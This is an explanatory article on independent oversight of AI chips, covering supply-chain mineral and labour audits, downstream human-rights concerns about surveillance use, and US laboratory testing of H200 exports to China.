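# Third-party oversight of AI computing hardware

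## What third-party oversight of AI hardware means

Third-party oversight of AI computing hardware means that an independent body checks how companies and governments make, sell, place and use the specialised chips that run AI systems. Those decisions can cause harm well before anyone uses an AI system. The ore may come from a mine that pays a militia, and the finished machine may end up with a secret police force. States already control some other technologies through their physical inputs, such as nuclear material and the chemicals covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) cite these examples in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and argue that AI chips are suited to similar controls.

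### The chips and the firms behind them

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the many multiplications and additions of AI in parallel, whereas an ordinary processor works through a few long chains of instructions. Nvidia's H200 is one example. Assemblers mount several accelerators, often eight, in a server. Operators then connect servers through a fast network to form a cluster, so that thousands of chips can work on a single model.

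Few firms design or manufacture AI accelerators. Nvidia and AMD design them for sale, while Google designs its own, called TPUs. Most chip designers don't own factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Sastry and colleagues report that Nvidia has over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the most common type of accelerator, though their sources for this figure date from 2021 and 2023.

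Ownership of the finished machines is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, calculates that the five largest "hyperscalers" (operators of very large data centres), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of what vendors have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and roughly three quarters of Google's share consists of its own TPUs. The best-known AI developers mostly rent. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Ownership and use differ so much that researchers now estimate them separately, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers use by five leading developers. Checking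 what such a developer does with its chips will usually involve both the developer and the company that owns them.

### Why hardware is easier to check than software or data

Data sets and trained models are files that can be copied easily while the original stays in place, so nobody can be sure of having found every copy. A chip is in one place at a time, and capacity that one customer is using is unavailable to others. Whoever holds the chip can stop others from using it, by cutting its power if necessary.

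Large clusters are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues describe a Microsoft data centre in Iowa, of the type that trained OpenAI's GPT-4, which probably had a power capacity above 100 megawatts. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Underground data centres exist, but as of 2024 nobody had shown that any of them housed an AI supercomputer.

Hardware oversight has limits. A finished model runs on far fewer chips than its training took, so an inspector who counts hardware will miss many copies in use. Some specialised models need little computing power and could still be dangerous. Developers might also spread training across many small machines. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in the magazine Asterisk in 2023, calculated that training GPT-3 on laptops would take about 10,000 MacBook Pros running for a month. The laptops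 would cost $24 million, compared with less than $1 million for the ordinary method. The employee took this as a sign that decentralised training was possible in principle but unattractive to anyone with a better option.

Chips can be counted, but a published total may still be an estimate. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a world total of more than 15 million "H100 equivalents", a unit based on an older Nvidia chip, which together draw over 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI based that total on financial reports and analysts' estimates, and its figures for Chinese owners leave out smuggled chips. An auditor with access to serial numbers could count chips whose number outside researchers now have to infer.

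### Measuring a chip and identifying it

US export rules express a chip's computing power as a single number, total processing performance (TPP). Compute Law Blog, a guide for lawyers and compliance officers, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can do in a second. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition in each step as separate operations. The H200's speed of 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers already includes this doubling, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832, as 3DTested's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* calculates. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same TPP. For a server, exporters add up the TPP of its chips, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, so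 eight H200s come to 126,656.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses chip exports, made a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 one of the conditions for case-by-case review of sales to China (BIS, 2026). TPP measures a chip's peak speed, so an idle H200 has the same TPP as one that runs day and night.

Counting chips also requires a way to tell them apart. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes hardware attestation as cryptographically signed evidence from a hardware component about its identity, configuration and operating state. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the evidence came from a genuine chip and that nobody altered it on the way.

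### One accelerator, from the mine to the scrapyard

The package and circuit board of an Nvidia H200 GPU contain tin, gold and other metals. The first moral decision in its production is whose ore to accept. Smelters and component makers make that decision, several contracts away from Nvidia, which decides how hard to press its suppliers about it.

When Nvidia's engineers design a chip, they determine what it can do and sometimes who will be able to buy it. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's H800 and H20 and AMD's MI308X among the chips that their makers designed around US export controls. This is legal, but the designer decides whether it respects the purpose of the controls. The designer also decides whether to build in attestation or a way to prove where the chip is.

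Manufacturing raises the question of whose orders are filled first. IFP, a US policy think tank, estimated that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, because both chips use the same kind of stacked memory. The estimate assumes that memory makers cannot raise their output, so it is best read as an upper bound. Still, if it is even roughly right, Nvidia and its suppliers choose between customers whenever they book factory time.

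When Nvidia sells a chip, it decides whom to supply, and it may need a government license for the sale. The buyer can be a firm that assembles servers, as Epoch AI points out, in which case the chip changes hands again before anyone switches it on. Nvidia may know only what the assembler tells it about the final user.

Whoever builds a data centre chooses its country, its power supply and the community it will be near. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. The owner is not always obvious, because outside investors sometimes hold part of a site through a joint venture, as with some data centres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

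A cloud company that owns chips decides who may rent their computing power. That decision can matter as much as the sale of the chips. Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad as well as buy chips, so export controls alone do not determine who uses the chips.

The renter decides what to compute. An H200 can rank advertisements or train a chatbot, but it can also be put to the uses that concerned the US government when it introduced its chip controls. A summary of the controls by KPMG (2022) mentions weapons design and the surveillance of persecuted ethnic minorities. The chip looks the same from the outside in every case, so a physical inspection reveals less about use than about any other stage.

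Some years later the owner resells the H200, recycles it or throws it away. A retired accelerator may still work, so disposal can amount to another sale with less scrutiny. The essay in Asterisk proposed a registry that would record each change of owner and track damaged and retired chips.

Most companies make only a few of these decisions. Google comes closest to making all of them, since it designs TPUs, owns them, rents them out and trains its own models on them. An audit of almost any other company covers only a small part of a chip's life. For example, a clean report on Nvidia's suppliers provides no evidence about a cloud company's customers.

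### Who does the checking

The term "third-party" comes from the wider practice of checking products and organisations against requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the two main international standards bodies, classifies checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself, either directly or through a consultant under its control. In a second-party check, the examiner has an interest as a user, and is typically a purchaser examining a supplier. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

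In second-party inspections, the buyer usually inspects the seller. In the chip trade, the seller may inspect the buyer to check whether exported chips went where the licence allows. Although the seller is not a user, it earns money if the buyer passes. That is reason enough to call its inspections second-party and to reserve "third-party" for bodies with no commercial stake in the result.

Government inspectors don't fit neatly into the second-party or third-party category. ISO/IEC counts regulators who protect consumers as second parties because they have a user interest. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classifies statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. Both classifications have some merit. An export-control officer makes no profit from the sale, but works for the government that wrote the rule and that may want the chips kept from a rival. A clearer term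 is state inspection, meaning a check by a government agency using legal powers. These powers matter because an officer may be able to demand entry where a private auditor needs an invitation or a contract.

ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence (freedom from another organisation's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). An independent firm may still hope to be hired again, and researchers have measured how much this biases findings in other industries.

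### Audits, monitoring, certificates and the power to stop

An audit gathers information about something and judges how far it meets stated requirements. The result applies only to the date of the audit. An auditor who counts 4,000 accelerators in a hall on Tuesday cannot say how many will be there on Friday. Brundage and colleagues, who write about audits of AI developers, warn that some conclusions about AI systems may become misleading within days or weeks. Hardware changes more slowly than software, but someone can still remove a server overnight.

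Continuous monitoring is meant to catch such changes. For example, chips could send attestations at intervals, or a meter could record a hall's power draw. Brundage and colleagues would combine monitoring with "live certification", in which a certificate lapses or is reviewed once the assumptions behind it no longer hold.

A certificate is a third party's statement that something meets the requirements. (ISO/IEC calls issuing such a statement "attestation", which is unrelated to signatures from chips.) The issuer can suspend or withdraw the certificate, but doing so does not stop the servers from running. ISO/IEC notes that the statement does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. A certificate matters where a buyer, an insurer or a licensing agency requires one.

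Stopping a shipment or a training run takes a different kind of authority, which normally belongs to the state or to whoever holds the chips. An independent auditor could do it only if a law or a contract gave it that right. The Asterisk essay lists fines, criminal penalties, confiscation and the termination of a training run as enforcement measures, and says enforcement would have to come within weeks or months to keep up with the technology. Sastry and colleagues discuss ways to spread the power, such as requiring several parties to agree before a risky training run can go ahead. They offer these as illustrations and disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable.

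### How a finding reaches a decision

A check can affect an ethical decision only if the checker establishes a fact, the fact reaches someone who can act on it, and a consequence follows. Suppose a cloud company has bought 10,000 H200s and declared that all of them will stay in one hall. An auditor reads the serial numbers and finds 7,000. If the contract lets the auditor report only to the company, the company may well face no consequences. If the report also goes to Nvidia and BIS, Nvidia can hold back the next shipment and BIS can refuse the next licence. A company that expects this has a reason not to move the 3,000 chips.

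Who receives an audit report matters as much as the auditor's skill. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full text, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. This protects trade secrets, but outsiders who want to apply pressure may lack the detail they need.

ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from validation, which confirms only that a claim about a future use is plausible. An auditor can verify that the chips were in the hall on the day of the visit, but can at most validate a buyer's promise to use them only for weather forecasting until there are records of what the chips did.

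Third-party oversight does not work without a standard. ISO/IEC notes in its definition of an audit that the requirements come before the audit, because otherwise the auditor would not know what information to collect. An auditor told to find out whether a data centre is "ethical" would have nothing to measure. People disagree, for example, about whether a chip company should refuse a lawful order from a government that jails dissidents, and checking serial numbers cannot settle that. The scheme owner has to choose an answer and write it down as a requirement, so the standard reflects the scheme owner's values. ISO/IEC defines the scheme owner as the person or organisation responsible for a set of such requirements, and allows it to be a public authority, a trade association or even the assessing body itself.

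Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria so that companies cannot pick the easy ones. They also insist that meaningful safety and security standards must exist. The freedom to choose metrics is of little use without agreement on what they should measure. The Asterisk essay likewise argues that a system of chip controls is "only as good as the standards it enforces", and its author leaves the choice of standards to the public and the government.

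### Complying with a rule and deciding well

A company can pass an honest audit and still make a bad decision about whom to rent its chips to. For example, a cloud company might import H200s under a valid licence, install them where it promised and file its reports on time, then rent them to an interior ministry that uses them to identify members of a persecuted minority in street-camera footage. If local law permitted this and the licence had no condition about it, an auditor who found every chip in its place would truthfully certify that the company complies.

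The scheme owner could, and probably should, add a condition on surveillance. That would deal with this ministry, but companies adapt to whatever the auditor measures. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that once a metric becomes a target, people tend to optimise for it and lose sight of its purpose. A chip designed to fall just under an export limit is a fair example. Brundage and colleagues also describe an "expectations gap" between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the auditor's narrower job. A newspaper reader who saw the cloud company's certificate might well take it as approval of the tenant, whom nobody had asked the auditor to examine.

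## Human-rights audits of chip suppliers and customers

Independent auditors already examine parts of the AI hardware trade on openly ethical grounds, but they mostly audit suppliers. They have probably audited the smelter that refined the tin in H200 chips, but they will probably never audit an interior ministry that rents those chips to pick out members of a minority in street footage.

### From the mine to the chipmaker

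The metals at issue are tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which the trade calls 3TG. Tin goes into solder, gold into contacts, tantalum into capacitors, and tungsten into some of the connections inside chips. Mines in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) produce all four, and armed groups there have taxed miners or seized mines. The US Congress responded in 2010 with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies listed on US stock exchanges, turned that section into a disclosure rule.

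The rule allows companies to buy Congolese ore, but a listed company whose products need one of the metals must make a reasonable inquiry into whether any of it came from the DRC or an adjoining country. If the company has reason to believe that some did, and that it wasn't scrap, it must investigate the source and chain of custody and publish a Conflict Minerals Report.

According to NVIDIA's *Form SD* (2025), which covers products made in 2024, the company first asked 130 direct suppliers to name the smelters and refiners behind their parts, using a standard template. Like Nvidia, most of these suppliers don't buy directly from smelters, so they have to ask their own suppliers. All 130 replied. Nvidia then compared the names with lists of plants that had passed an audit.

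Auditors concentrate on smelters because smelting is the last stage at which ore can be traced to a mine. Ore travels to the smelter in bags with papers that name a mine, but the smelter mixes metal from many mines before it goes to thousands of component makers. There are also far fewer smelters than mines or component makers, so one audit can serve hundreds of electronics companies.

The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, runs the main scheme for auditing smelters, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process. An independent auditor visits the smelter, compares its purchases with its stock and sales, and inspects the documents on where the ore came from. Smelters take part voluntarily, mainly because customers such as Nvidia ask them to. Since 2013, Nvidia has written directly to more than 100 smelters to encourage them to take part.

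Nvidia counted up to 246 processing plants in its supply chain. As of March 2025, 211 of them had passed an audit, 3 were undergoing one, and 27 had stopped operating or turned out not to be smelters. The other 5 had passed for 2024 but had since lost their status. Excluding the 27, about 96% of the plants had a valid audit. The share of metal that came from audited plants could be different, because one large smelter may supply more than 50 small ones. The 246 is an upper limit because a supplier may list every smelter it deals with, including some whose metal never reached an Nvidia product.

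Thirty-nine of the plants that passed bought ore from the DRC or its neighbours. A smelter can therefore buy from the region and still pass if the auditor accepts its evidence about the trade. Allowing this is probably better for Congolese miners than a boycott.

NVIDIA says it has no direct relationship with any smelter and no independent means of tracing ore. It could not determine the origin of all the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold (3TG) in its products, and it warns that the information it relies on may be incomplete or fraudulent. AMD has a similar policy and aims to use only smelters that conform to third-party audit programmes.

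The auditor who visits the smelter is a third party. RMI, which owns the audit scheme, is less independent because its members include the companies that buy the metal. Nvidia supports the audits indirectly through its membership. These companies want responsibly sourced metal, but also an uninterrupted supply. When the 5 plants lost their status, Nvidia worked with its suppliers to encourage the plants to rejoin the programme, although its policy also allows it to have such plants removed.

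### The audit that companies can avoid

The SEC's rule originally provided for a second audit, of the chipmaker's own report. A company that had to file a Conflict Minerals Report would hire an independent private-sector auditor to check whether the design of its investigation followed a recognised framework, in practice the OECD's guidance, and whether the company had done what it described. The auditor would not have to decide whether the metal had financed a militia.

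Few companies have ever needed this audit. In 2014 a US appeals court held that the government could not force companies to state that their products had "not been found to be DRC conflict free", because this violated their freedom of speech. The SEC then said it would require the audit only of companies that chose to call a product conflict-free. In 2017 its staff said they would not recommend action against companies that left out the account of their investigation.

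A company must pay for an auditor only if it declares its products conflict-free, which gives it an incentive to avoid that claim. Nvidia describes conflict-free metal as a goal and does not declare that its products meet it.

### Labour audits in the factories

Nvidia owns no factories, so the people who assemble its servers work for other companies. It requires those companies to follow the code of conduct of the Responsible Business Alliance (RBA), an industry association that Nvidia joined in 2007 and that also runs the minerals initiative. Each supplier completes a self-assessment questionnaire every year, which is a first-party check. Nvidia also expects a third-party on-site audit every two years to check the answers.

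In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia reviewed audits of 45% of its "strategic" suppliers, bringing the two-year total to 93%, according to NVIDIA's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026*. Auditors commonly found problems with working hours, wages, emergency preparedness, occupational safety and "freely chosen employment", which means the absence of forced labour. Recruitment fees are a known risk to freely chosen employment because they can leave migrant workers in debt to an agent before they start work. Nvidia worked with suppliers to end these fees and reports that it requires strategic suppliers to complete every corrective action.

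Suppliers can share one audit with several customers, who see the findings and can act on them. The RBA's annual report gives the public only anonymous totals, so a worker's family or a journalist can't learn from it which factory failed. The commercial penalty also looks light. Nvidia scores its strategic suppliers every quarter, and the score may affect how much business they get, but environmental and social performance together make up only 5% of it. A factory that delivers good boards on time could do badly on labour and still keep a high score, although Nvidia has adjusted its business with suppliers that fell below its minimum requirements.

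### What happened in eastern Congo

Mineral audits are among the few ethical checks on hardware whose results anyone has tried to measure. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, concluded in October 2024 that the SEC's rule had not reduced violence in the DRC and had probably had no effect in neighbouring countries. Its statistical analyses covered the occurrence and number of violent events in the eastern DRC. GAO also found that the rule was associated with a spread of violence in certain territories with small-scale gold mines, according to an extract republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The SEC disagreed with some of the findings and criticised parts of the method. GAO made adjustments, but these did not materially change the result.

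How damaging this is depends on what the rule was expected to do. Armed groups in the DRC have other sources of money, and the experts GAO interviewed would not have expected disclosure alone to reduce violence much. But they and people in the industry credited the rule with encouraging responsible sourcing and making companies aware of conditions at the mines. Every smelter in Nvidia's supply chain could also avoid militia ore while a militia sells the same amount to someone else. The audits would then have changed whose money reaches the militia, which matters morally to the buyer but may not help people living near the mine.

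Records of where minerals come from are also weak. GAO estimated that 63% of the companies that filed in 2023 reached a preliminary view of where their minerals came from. Of those that investigated further, 62% could not determine the source.

Smelter auditors depend on records made at the mine, which have long been disputed. ITSCI, a scheme set up by the tin and tantalum industries, tracks ore from small mines in central Africa. State agents tag each bag with a number at or near the mine and again after processing, and record the weights. *The ITSCI Laundromat*, a 2022 investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, alleged that agents had tagged large amounts of ore from mines that had not passed inspection, including some controlled by armed groups, and that such ore made up to 90% of the total in certain areas.

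ITSCI rejected the allegations, denied that it tolerated or facilitated illegal trade, and pointed to the incidents it records and follows up itself. This defence has some merit, since a scheme that looks for fraud will find some, and ITSCI's staff can't dismiss a state agent who sells tags. But even if ITSCI acts in good faith, its tags may not prove where the ore came from, which is what the buyer in California wants to know. RMI removed ITSCI from its list of recognised schemes in October 2022.

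A smelter's auditor may check the documents correctly and still approve ore from the wrong mine. Any audit of chips that starts from someone else's records could have a similar weakness.

### What a seller owes to the people its customers harm

The most widely accepted downstream standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They are not law, but they set out every company's responsibility to respect human rights, beyond obeying the laws of the countries where it operates.

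Under the principles, a company can cause harm, contribute to harm that someone else causes, or be directly linked to harm through its products and a business relationship without causing or contributing to it. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so and help to put it right. A company that is only linked to harm should use its leverage over the other party, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. That last decision should take into account how severe the harm is and how important the relationship is to the company.

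Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company should look for harms it may be involved in, act on what it finds, track whether the action worked, and tell people what it did. If it can't examine every customer, it should start where the risk is most serious. The principles don't require a third-party audit, but they call for feedback from outside the company, including from the people affected.

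Whether a chipmaker contributes to human-rights harm or is only linked to it depends largely on the form of the sale. If Nvidia sells H200s to a distributor and a police force buys two of them a year later, Nvidia probably has little more than a link to what the police do. If its engineers help a camera manufacturer add face recognition to a product line for the police, Nvidia could reasonably be described as contributing, even if the chip is the same.

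Nvidia lists the Guiding Principles among those it supports. In fiscal 2025 it identified five main human-rights risks, including "responsible product use". It reports that 93% of its suppliers had an audit in two years. For product use, it describes responsible design and tools that customers can use to make products safer, but does not say how many customers it has examined. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index Nvidia Aug 2025* (2025) likewise cites a supply-side measure, the company's minerals policy, in its entry on conflict-affected areas. A shareholder resolution asks Nvidia to publish a report. ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, lists the resolution under AI, conflict zones and military contracts.

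### American chips in Chinese policing

The fullest account of the consequences of such sales is an Associated Press investigation, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025). It draws on leaked emails, confidential government and company documents, thousands of procurement records and more than 100 interviews. Kang found that American companies supplied most of the technology on which the Chinese police built their surveillance systems. In Xinjiang, officials used such systems to grade Uyghurs by risk, sometimes on a 100-point scale that deducted points for growing a beard or for being Uyghur.

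Most of this concerned databases, storage and software, but accelerators were used for video surveillance. Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to camera systems, which the authorities used across the country, including in Xinjiang and Tibet. Those partnerships lasted until the US imposed sanctions. In 2022 Nvidia posted on its WeChat account that two other Chinese surveillance firms, Watrix and GEOAI, were using its chips for patrol drones and for systems that recognise people by their walk. Procurement records show that Nvidia and Intel chips remained critical to Chinese policing systems in 2025.

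IPVM, a research publication on the surveillance industry, found at least eight Chinese police projects whose tender documents required Nvidia and Intel chips for software to detect Uyghurs. Campaign for Uyghurs' *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent* relays the finding. The group is an interested party, but the tender documents are good evidence because the police wrote them for their own use. They show that the police asked for these chips, but not that suppliers delivered them.

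Intel told IPVM that it had not known of the use, which it condemned, and that it did not always control where its chips ended up. Nvidia did not respond to IPVM but later told the Associated Press that it makes no surveillance systems or software, does not work with the police in China, and no longer has relationships with Watrix or GEOAI. IBM said it had prohibited sales to the police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. The Xinjiang government said it uses surveillance against terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnic group.

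Several of the companies, including Intel, said they comply with export controls. That may well be true, since a US ban on police equipment for China, which dates from the aftermath of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, does not account for general-purpose products. Four lawyers told Kang that such sales could violate the spirit of the export laws, if not the letter, which the companies denied. Under the Guiding Principles, companies' responsibilities go beyond obeying the law, and a chipmaker that has read the tender documents can hardly claim ignorance.

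Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a chance to give a fuller answer when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. The hearing, titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage: Oversight of US Export Controls" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), dealt mainly with smuggling and national security. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* lists his stance on the Uyghur genocide as a subject senators raised, but reports no answer. Huang did say that Nvidia took a couple of years to realise that a chip company's ultimate goal is to comply fully with the law, a standard that a lawful chip sale to a camera company would meet.

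### The gap in European law

The European Union has come closest to making human-rights due diligence compulsory. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 requires large companies to look for and act on harm in their "chain of activities". This chain covers everything upstream, from the extraction of raw materials to the finished product. Downstream, it covers only distribution, transport and storage that a business partner carries out for or on behalf of the company, so it excludes what a buyer does with the product.

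The chain also excludes the distribution, transport and storage of a dual-use product (one with both civilian and military uses) once a government has authorised its export under the EU's regulation on such goods. Lawmakers presumably did not want to second-guess a licensing officer who had already considered the buyer. But licensing officers mostly ask about weapons and security, and may have attached no condition on use in policing. The EU exclusion may not apply to a chip that goes from Taiwan to China under a US licence, but the use of the chip was never covered anyway.

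Amendments that the EU adopted in early 2026 narrowed the directive to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover inside the EU. Its duties start in 2029. The amendments appear to have left the downstream exclusions unchanged, so a large chipmaker could have a legal duty in Europe to investigate a mine that supplies its tantalum but not a police force that uses its chips.

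### Why auditors visit smelters and not customers

Money explains much of the difference between supplier and customer audits. If Nvidia drops a tin smelter, its suppliers can buy the same metal elsewhere at a similar price, whereas dropping a customer costs it a sale. A supplier also has a reason to let auditors in, because it wants the next order. A ministry of public security that has already paid for its servers has no such reason and may regard an audit as espionage.

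An honest audit may be difficult even when the customer agrees to it. In 2020 several international firms stopped labour audits in Xinjiang, where workers could not talk freely to inspectors. Auditing surveillance there would be even harder, because the people the audit is meant to protect would have to complain about the police to an auditor the police had let in.

Upstream auditors can also compare a smelter's purchases with its output, or a time sheet with a payslip, whereas what an accelerator computes isn't visible from outside. Sellers that fear liability have some reason not to commission reports on their customers, because a report would show what the seller knew. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement have sued Cisco over its alleged role in their persecution, and the company told the Associated Press that such claims could open the "floodgates" to lawsuits over lawful exports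 of ordinary goods.

Part of the downstream trade is concentrated enough to audit. The five hyperscalers that own most of the world's AI computing power could serve as a point of audit, much as smelters do, with the auditor examining how each one screens its tenants. These audits would miss the police projects that IPVM found, whose servers may have come through resellers a few at a time.

For chips that reach Chinese police, the better method may be the one reporters have already used, which is to read the tenders in which police forces name the chips they want. An independent auditor with access to Nvidia's sales records could compare the tenders and the winning bidders with the distributors Nvidia supplies, without visiting China or opening a server. Nvidia could then cut off a distributor, as it can have a smelter removed, and would no longer be supplying the equipment. But the police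 might switch to Chinese chips, which the government was already promoting when IPVM made its finding, so the effect on people in Xinjiang could be as small as the effect GAO found on violence in the DRC.

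## Laboratory tests and security reviews of chips

A laboratory can measure an accelerator directly, whereas a smelter's auditor has to rely on paperwork filled in at a mine. Since January 2026, the US government has made such measurements a condition of some sales to China. Before Nvidia ships H200s there, an independent laboratory has to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than Nvidia said they were.

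Officials in Beijing worry instead that Nvidia's products may contain functions the company hasn't disclosed. Laboratories are much worse at determining whether a product has such functions.

### The testing clause in the H200 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to review applications to sell chips of this class to China with a "presumption of denial", so applicants could expect a refusal. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, according to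 3DTested for the bandwidth figure.

The exporter also has to meet nine requirements in its application. Among other things, it certifies that American customers won't wait longer for their chips, that China will receive at most half as much of the product as US customers have (measured in total computing power), and that neither the buyer nor anyone who rents the chips remotely is a military user. The exporter vouches for eight of the nine itself, sometimes relying on what the buyer has told it. Only the ninth, a laboratory review of every shipment before it leaves the United States, involves an independent body.

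The exporter engages the lab and presumably pays its fees. The lab must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo may control it. The lab may not hold a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, or benefit from the export except through its testing fee.

The lab also needs the expertise to confirm four figures from the licence application: the chip's TPP, its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which the chip exchanges data with the rest of the system) and the capacity of the memory inside its package. The exporter must also declare the chip's peak power consumption, but the rule doesn't list it among the figures the lab confirms.

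If the chips match their description, the lab gives the exporter a certificate, which the exporter sends to BIS before the goods leave. Chips cannot be exported under the new policy without this certificate, so a failed test should stop the shipment. By comparison, a smelter that fails its audit may lose some customers.

The rule is less clear about what happens after a failed test. It doesn't require the lab to tell BIS, so an exporter could withhold a bad result and perhaps try another lab. BIS can, however, confirm the exporter's certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. It can also revoke a lab's qualification at any time and for any reason, and all exporters using that lab then lose access to case-by-case review until they name a new one. This gives a lab a reason to be careful, but the lab also has a reason to please Nvidia, which may be its main or only customer for this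 work. Other industries have tried various remedies for this conflict of interest.

### How much a sample can show

In the preamble to the rule, BIS allows the lab to test a representative sample of each batch instead of every chip, and the lab chooses the sample. The binding text doesn't mention sampling, and BIS gives no sample size in either place.

Suppose that a share p of the chips in a large batch don't match their description, and that the lab draws n chips at random. Each chip it draws has a chance of 1 − p of being as described. The chance that all n are as described is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one misdescribed chip is:

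1 − (1 − p)^n

For a few sample sizes, this comes to:

| Chips tested | 5% misdescribed | 1% misdescribed | 0.5% misdescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 45% | 26% |
| 300 | over 99% | 95% | 78% |
| 600 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

If 50 chips in a shipment of 10,000 (0.5%) are misdescribed, a lab that tests 60 chips at random will miss all of them about three times in four. If all 60 match their description, the lab can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 5% of the shipment is misdescribed.

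The arithmetic also assumes that the lab picks chips one at a time from the whole batch. To save effort, a lab might instead open eight servers of eight chips each and test all 64. If the misdescribed chips fill 5% of the servers, the chance of finding any is 34%, compared with 96% for 64 chips drawn separately. An exporter who knows in advance which pallets the lab will open can reduce the chance to zero.

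Because every shipment needs its own review, an exporter who repeatedly includes noncompliant chips is increasingly likely to be caught. If these chips made up 0.5% of each shipment and the lab tested only 60 chips from each, the exporter would have a 95% chance of being caught by the tenth shipment.

It's hard to see why Nvidia would try this, since fifty better chips aren't worth losing a licence. A wrong figure for the whole product line seems somewhat more plausible, and in that case testing one chip would reveal as much as testing sixty. The difficulty then is the measurement. The lab has to confirm that the four figures are "at or below" the declared ones, but timing a chip on a set of calculations shows only that it can go at least that fast. Firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device, might be holding the chip back. If the buyer could later change the firmware,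 the chip could pass the test in the United States and exceed its declared speed in China. To confirm an upper limit, the lab has to know how many arithmetic units the chip contains and how fast they can run, which probably requires Nvidia's design documents.

### What the labs have tested so far

Exporters must give BIS the lab's name and address, but neither BIS nor Nvidia appears to have published these details or any test results. The number of chips exported to China is also uncertain. In a letter released by his office, Senator Coons asked the Commerce Department how many H200s it had licensed for China and how many had shipped by 30 April. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

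Deliveries picked up after that. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 chips in the summer of 2026, in the first significant deliveries. Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, and that it was no longer shipping them. It gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

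The Korea Herald's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions* gives a price of about $27,000 per H200. If all the money had been for H200s at that price, Nvidia would have sold roughly 89,000 of them. Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, said in January that the rule would allow about two million such chips into China, so actual sales have been far below the cap.

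These figures are hard to reconcile with the stock in Hong Kong. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites people who told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there for permission to enter the mainland. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may still own many of them, since Tom's Hardware relayed a report in August that the company was holding some 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. If the chips reached Hong Kong under the new policy, a US lab should have reviewed every shipment, but the published figures don't show whether one did. CNA's sources also described small quantities arriving through intermediaries and indirect routes, and labs would not have reviewed any chips that went undeclared.

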